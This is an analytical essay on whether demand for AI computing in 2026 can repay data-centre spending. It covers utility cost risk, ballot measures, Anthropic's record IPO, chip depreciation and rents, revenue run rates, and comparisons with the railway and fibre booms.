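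If a data centre closes early, someone else has to pay for the power equipment built to serve it. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a power station and lines for one data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the owner leaves after ten years, the utility's other customers or its shareholders must pay the remaining $667 million. A contract that obliged the owner to pay for at least 20 years in total would reduce this to $333 million. Some American utilities now ask data centre developers to commit to long periods of minimum payments, which moves part of the risk back to the companies that made the forecast.

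Opponents won nearly all of the 41 local measures on data centres that voters in ten American states decided on 3 November 2026, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Most of the measures were to restrict construction. The opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Two days later OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure for future American data centres that it owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). The promise excludes most of the capacity OpenAI has contracted for, which Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon will supply. OpenAI also proposed rules to protect residents no matter who builds the data centre, but other companies would have to agree to them.

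The votes raise the cost and risk of new projects, and Reuters listed them among investors' worries that week. But they may help companies that already own data centres, because limiting construction would make surplus capacity less likely. Rivals of the railway and fibre builders faced no such limit.

### Falling shares and a record listing

AI shares began to fall in late October, after the large technology companies reported their results. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion of market value, according to InternetUA's *Техногіганти витратять $750 млрд на штучний інтелект попри уповільнення основного бізнесу* (2026). The disappointing figures were mostly in older businesses. Alphabet's advertising revenue grew at its slowest rate in five quarters, and sales at Amazon's own online stores rose only 2%. Microsoft's cloud revenue, which depends much more on AI, grew 48%. Investors seem to have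 worried more about whether advertising and shopping could keep paying for AI than about demand for it.

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Chip shares fell further, losing a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, but only to half a percent below its 5 November level. These falls are large but well short of the 40% that Greenwood, Shleifer and You counted as a crash.

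A fall in share prices doesn't prove that the forecasts were wrong, because prices also respond to interest rates, politics and investors' willingness to take risks. But it makes the plans harder to finance, because a company whose share price has fallen by a quarter must sell a third more shares to raise the same amount. Companies that need outside money to finish their data centres could therefore have to cut back even if demand is as strong as they expected.

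Anthropic went public during this period. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, but investors paid $83. The sale raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier stock market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the sale price, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The closing price was 13% below the opening price.

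CBS News valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion at the day's highest price, $114.99, while Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, valued it at $1.3 trillion at the close. The price fell only 15% between the two, so the estimates must be based on different share counts.

The listing shows that investors would still pay for growth in AI at a bad time for the market, and it gave Anthropic enough cash to cover more than a year of its commitments. It is weaker evidence of what the company is worth. Anthropic sold less than a tenth of its shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for all of them. Up to a fifth of the shares on offer were for members of the public (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Goldfarb and Kirsch list inexperienced investors as a warning sign, but offering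 shares to the public doesn't show how experienced the buyers were.

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Together, SpaceX, Alphabet and Anthropic sold about $240 billion of shares in six months. In the study by Greenwood, Shleifer and You, share issues were more common in the industries that went on to crash. But the study counted the firms that issued shares rather than the dollars they raised, and three sales, however large, are too few to show whether AI resembles those industries.

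## Whether demand for AI computing can repay the spending

In late 2026 customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a rate of about $150 billion a year, roughly five times the rate at the end of 2025. The fibre builders had no comparable evidence of demand. But AI chips lose value much faster than buried cable, so they have to earn their cost back within a few years.

### What the equipment must earn

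Suppose a company spends $100 billion on chips and wants a 10% return. If the chips last six years and earn the same amount each year, they must bring in about $23 billion a year after electricity, staff and repairs. (A dollar a year for six years is worth $4.36 today, and 100 ÷ 4.36 = 23.)

A chip rarely earns as much in its last year as in its first, because newer chips do the same work for less. Roodman and Bye found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) that the cost of reaching a fixed score on AI tests has fallen about 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of compute. If that means compute takes six years to become 13 times cheaper, its price falls about 35% a year (13^(1/6) = 1.53). The last column below assumes that a chip's earnings fall at that rate.

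| Life of the chips | Yearly income needed per $100 billion, if earnings stay level | First-year income needed, if earnings fall 35% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six years | $23 billion | $47 billion |
| Five years | $26 billion | $48 billion |
| Three years | $40 billion | $57 billion |

When a chip's earnings fall 35% a year, it earns only 12% as much in its sixth year as in its first. Most of its return therefore comes from the first two or three years, and a sixth year adds very little.

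Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026. If two-thirds of that goes on equipment that lasts five years and the rest on buildings and power supplies that last 30, the spending must bring in about $154 billion a year after running costs. That rises to $222 billion if the equipment lasts three years.

The money ultimately has to come from the people and companies that use AI. Suppose running costs take a quarter of what chip owners charge, and AI companies spend 60% of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. For chip owners to earn $154 billion a year after running costs, AI companies would need about $340 billion in annual revenue, more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic were taking in. This overstates the gap, because the four companies also rent computers to many other customers and use them for their own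 search, advertising and shopping services.

If the four companies repeat their 2026 spending every year until 2030, the equipment will have to earn about $770 billion a year by 2031. On the same assumptions, that requires about $1.7 trillion of annual AI revenue, or 11 times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026. If no one else contributed, their revenue would have to grow about 62% a year for five years.

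### How long chips last

Technology companies decide, subject to audit, how many years to spread a server's cost over. Microsoft raised the period from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. In January 2025, Meta raised its period to five and a half years, a change it expected to reduce that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. The same month, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing faster.

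Depreciating AI chips over a longer period raises reported profit without bringing in more cash. Spreading $100 billion over six years produces an annual expense of $16.7 billion, compared with $33.3 billion over three years. The investor Michael Burry, who thinks AI chips last only two or three years, estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

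Rental prices are better evidence of what a chip is worth, but they conflict. In 2023, renting an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, cost about $8 an hour. By late 2024 some marketplaces offered it for under $2. The 2023 price reflected a severe shortage, though, and many large customers had long contracts at other prices. Michael Intrator, who runs the chip-rental company CoreWeave, told CNBC in November 2025 that a batch of H100s had come off contract and that he had immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price. His company has borrowed heavily to buy such chips, so he had reason to pick a favourable example.

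Old chips do keep running. Intrator said that customers had booked all of CoreWeave's A100s, a 2020 model, and a Google executive said in the same month that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were fully in use. An owner will run an old chip as long as it earns more than its electricity costs, just as utilities kept finished reactors running, so continued use doesn't show that the chip is earning enough to repay its purchase price.

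Old chips may also be falling behind faster at running AI agents, the fastest-growing kind of work. Agents carry out long tasks on their own and depend heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Because of newer chip designs, the average unit of compute could do almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

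A shortage of computing power makes it hard to tell how long AI chips will stay profitable, because even old chips rent for good prices when buyers are as desperate for short-term compute as Anthropic was in the third quarter of 2026. If demand weakened, rents would fall and companies would retire old chips sooner. A company that overestimates demand will therefore probably also overestimate how long its chips will last.

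### What customers are paying

AI companies usually report a "run rate", which is recent revenue extended over a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and a month of subscriptions by 12 (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*), so one strong month can raise the figure a great deal. The table combines Ehsan's figures with those You and Bye (2026) collected in *An update on AI's most important number*.

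| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Average growth per month since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 20% |
| End of March 2026 | more than $27 billion | more than 44% |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | about 25% |
| End of September 2026 | about $71 billion | 4.5% |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 14% |

Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, argued in mid-October that the company's revenue had barely grown from July to September. He was right that growth had slowed sharply. Anthropic then added $10 billion to its run rate in October, so the slowdown was at least partly temporary. A lack of compute may explain some of it, since Anthropic was buying short-term capacity at the time. Anthropic has also warned investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply.

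Run rates are company figures, but the quarterly revenue behind them is real. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier. OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, and *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts it at about $70 billion in late November. Some of Anthropic's gains came from overtaking OpenAI, so You and Bye added the two companies' revenue together. The combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and had risen 3.5-fold in 2026 by August.

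The cloud companies' revenue is growing quickly too. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue grew 103% from a year earlier, and Amazon's grew 39% to $46.0 billion, an increase worth about $52 billion a year. Amazon's capital expenditure in 2025, including its warehouses, was about $131 billion. Under the same assumptions about equipment and buildings, that spending has to earn about $28 billion a year, which the new cloud revenue covers if less than 46% of it goes to running costs. Amazon's 2025 spending therefore looks affordable so far, provided that customers keep paying for the rest of the chips' lives, but its 2026 spending is two-thirds higher.

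Ehsan points out that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic returns to them as cloud spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, so it probably spent about $2.5 billion a year earlier. Google's cloud business took in about $15 billion in the third quarter of 2025, which means that Google's and Amazon's cloud businesses together grew by about $28 billion. Even if Anthropic bought all its compute from those two companies, its purchases would account for roughly a quarter of that growth at most. OpenAI's purchases would add to that share.

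EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) says that more than 11,900 Anthropic customers had each brought in at least $100,000 of revenue over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 1,900 of them had brought in at least $1 million and about 250 at least $10 million. Those minimums add up to only about $5 billion, and Anthropic's revenue was more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, so the counts can't show whether it depends on a few very large accounts. It does depend heavily on AI coding. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the company's share of businesses' spending on AI coding at 54% and warns that its revenue base would narrow if that market stopped growing.

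It is harder to establish how much customers gain from AI than how much they pay for it. Businesses that pay by use can leave at short notice, so their growing bills suggest that they find the models useful, though some are surely still experimenting. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six leading models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, so people still have to check the results. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article, writing as Mira, argued that the full cost of a finished task includes this checking and any repeated attempts, and probably falls much more slowly than the cost of passing a test.

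### Cheaper answers and bigger bills

If the price falls 13-fold, customers must buy 13 times as much for revenue to stay the same. If they buy only ten times as much, revenue falls 23%. For revenue to grow fourfold, they must buy 52 times as much.

Roodman and Bye's 13-fold figure is an average across five tests in mathematics, science and games. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge extra for a new ability for a short time, until its rivals catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a somewhat slower fall of five- to tenfold a year.

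Most customers don't keep buying the same quality of answer, however. *The Price of Progress* also found that the cost of running the best available models rises three- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning before they answer. Suppose a company spends $300,000 a year on a million questions at 30 cents each. A year later it could get the same quality for about $23,000. If it instead moves half the questions to a new model that costs 90 cents a question, its bill rises to about $460,000. Even if it asks no more questions than before, moving just under a third of them is enough to keep the bill at $300,000.

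This is how AI revenue has grown so fast while prices collapsed, and it means that AI companies' income depends on producing better models that customers consider worth paying for. If a company stopped improving its models, the price of what it sells would soon be falling 13-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best free models that run on a home computer trail the leading models by a year or less.

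AI companies can't treat training as a one-off cost. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, only 15% of its revenue, but $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and new models. Anthropic says it earns more than $2 for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. Its first-half revenue was only $1.35 for every dollar of the two costs combined, so the company must be using a narrower or more recent measure.

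Anthropic's customers pay far more than it costs to serve them, which partly answers the economist Nils Lehr's objection that AI prices may be falling because investors are subsidising users. Investors may still be subsidising model training and OpenAI's free users.

### The case for the forecast

Revenue has been catching up with spending. At the end of 2025, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $30 billion, or 7% of the roughly $410 billion that the four largest companies had spent on capital expenditure that year. By late November 2026 the share had risen to 21%, even though capital expenditure was much larger. Epoch AI wrote that month that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Anthropic was also short of compute because it had planned cautiously.

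Forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach by June 2022 on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of AI performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters chosen for their past accuracy put it at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

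Someone extending the trend of earlier AI models would have underestimated recent progress. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the leading score has risen 14 points a year since models that reason before answering appeared in September 2024. Models that don't reason first have improved by 6 points a year.

These misses are good reason to doubt anyone who expects AI to stop improving soon, but they are weaker evidence about how much revenue AI will earn. The makers of driverless trucks were right that their technology would work, but most lost their investors' money. Railway investors in 1845 had also seen the sceptics proved wrong, and took this as a reason to build much more.

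### The case against it

The spending already takes almost all the cash that the cloud companies earn. Barclays expected their capital expenditure to rise from 61% of operating cash flow in 2025 to 91% in 2026 and 97% in 2028, according to 虎嗅网. A company in that position must borrow or sell shares if its revenue falls even slightly below forecast. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, and has told investors that it will not make a profit before 2030.

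Blodget notes that rising interest rates are also making debt more expensive for CoreWeave and other chip-rental companies, which have borrowed tens of billions of dollars. Lack of money has not yet stopped the largest AI companies, though. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged from a study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on these companies' growth in compute. Anthropic's record share sale three months later supported that view.

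Cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, could take customers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat is smaller than it looks because the leading companies' own models are also rapidly becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). PitchBook says that a lead on benchmarks fades within six to 12 months, but that large customers build Anthropic's tools into their own systems and find it hard to switch. These arguments help explain why customers stay, but they don't show that customers will pay enough to repay the spending, because a company that matches its cheapest rival's price earns less from each task.

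Open models are less of a threat to companies that own chips, since a customer who switches to an open model still needs a computer to run it. The cloud companies would lose mainly if customers ran the models on their own machines, or if OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer pay for the capacity they had ordered.

OpenAI's expected growth is the hardest part to defend. According to 金融界's *Anthropic年化营收预计突破千亿美元，OpenAI预计2030年营收达3500亿美元* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, OpenAI forecast revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of 77% a year for four years. You and Bye say it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion of revenue to grow more than 100% a year, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. So few companies are comparable that past growth rates give little guidance on whether OpenAI can meet its forecast.

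### Comparing AI with fibre and railways

| | Railways in 1845 | Fibre in 1998 | AI computing in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence of demand | real revenue on older lines, inflated forecasts for new ones | no complete traffic figures after 1994 | quarterly revenue from paying customers |
| Life of the asset | decades | decades | about three to six years for chips, decades for buildings |
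| Funding | shareholders paying in instalments | heavy borrowing, some of it from suppliers | mostly the companies' own cash at first, with more outside money in 2026 |
| Idle capacity | new lines opened faster than traffic grew | 2.7% of fibre in use by 2002 | shortage |

AI differs from fibre most in its evidence of demand. Most fibre investors relied on a false growth rate for traffic and had no official figures to check it against, whereas anyone can read Anthropic's revenue in its filings. The railways are a closer match for AI, since revenue on the older lines was real and growing in 1845. Investors wrongly assumed that the next lines would earn as much as the first. AI investors could make the same mistake if the most valuable uses, such as coding, came first.

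Because chips have short lives, investors lose more if demand arrives late. Idle fibre was still in good condition when traffic caught up with it, but a chip left idle for five years would earn only about an eighth of its original rent. A surplus of chips would also end sooner, because if companies stopped buying, up to a third of the chips in use would reach the end of their lives each year and the shortage would return. Investors would therefore lose money faster than the fibre companies did, but prices could also recover sooner.

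Aswath Damodaran, who teaches company valuation at New York University, has argued that the dot-com boom, unlike AI, involved little capital expenditure. That is true of the websites, but American telecoms companies spent roughly $150 billion in the same boom. His contrast does hold for scale, because the four companies' spending in 2026 alone exceeds that of the whole American telecoms boom, even after allowing for an American economy that is now about three times as large in dollar terms.

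虎嗅网 also argues that AI differs from the dot-com boom because shares are cheaper relative to profits. In June 2026 companies in the Nasdaq index traded at about 27 times their annual profits, compared with more than 150 times at the peak in 2000. The lower valuations make a collapse in share prices less likely, but they are weak evidence that the data centres will earn back their cost. Profits in 2026 came largely from advertising, software and existing cloud customers. They also included gains on AI companies' shares, such as the $53.4 billion that Amazon reported in the second quarter, mostly from its stake in Anthropic.

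The current shortage of compute is weak evidence that demand will repay the spending. Internet capacity was also short in the mid-1990s, and the glut came only after suppliers had caught up. Much of the AI capacity that companies have ordered will arrive between 2027 and 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the planned computers could run more AI agents than the United States has workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper limit of nearly 2 billion agents worldwide, if they all use cheap models. Whether the spending is repaid depends less on how many agents can run than on whether people have enough useful work for them.

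### Figures that would show the forecast failing

Several companies have made forecasts, or signed contracts, that outsiders can check against figures due over the next two or three years.

| Figure | What the plans require | When it should appear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2026 | more than $100 billion | early 2027 |
| Period over which companies depreciate servers | still five to six years | annual reports, from early 2027 |
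| Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2027 | about $118 billion | late 2027 |
| Growth of Amazon's cloud revenue in 2027 | more than 40% | early 2028 |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2028 | about $112 billion | early 2029, if OpenAI publishes it |

In September, Anthropic expected to reach the first figure, according to a *New York Times* report that 金融界 relays. Reaching it requires growth of 11% a month in November and December. A near miss would mean little, since Anthropic says holidays affect usage.

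Reaching $118 billion in revenue in the year to September 2027 is a more demanding test. Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion that year under its existing commitments, and it would need that much revenue to keep those payments to 60% of revenue, the share it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue would have to average about $29 billion a quarter, 74% more than in that quarter. If it stayed at the third quarter's level, it would not cover the commitments.

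OpenAI needs $64 billion of revenue in 2027 to grow steadily towards its 2030 forecast. Its run rate had already passed that in November 2026, so its 2028 revenue will be a better test than its 2027 revenue.

A cloud company's growth could slow because demand is weak or because it has no spare computers to rent out. Rents on older chips help to distinguish the two cases, because they should hold up in a shortage and fall quickly in a glut. If Amazon's cloud growth dropped well below 40% while rents on three-year-old chips fell faster than 35% a year, the most likely explanation would be that companies had built too much. Investors should be able to see both figures by early 2028, when chips installed in 2026 will be about a quarter of the way through a six-year life, or halfway through a three-year one.
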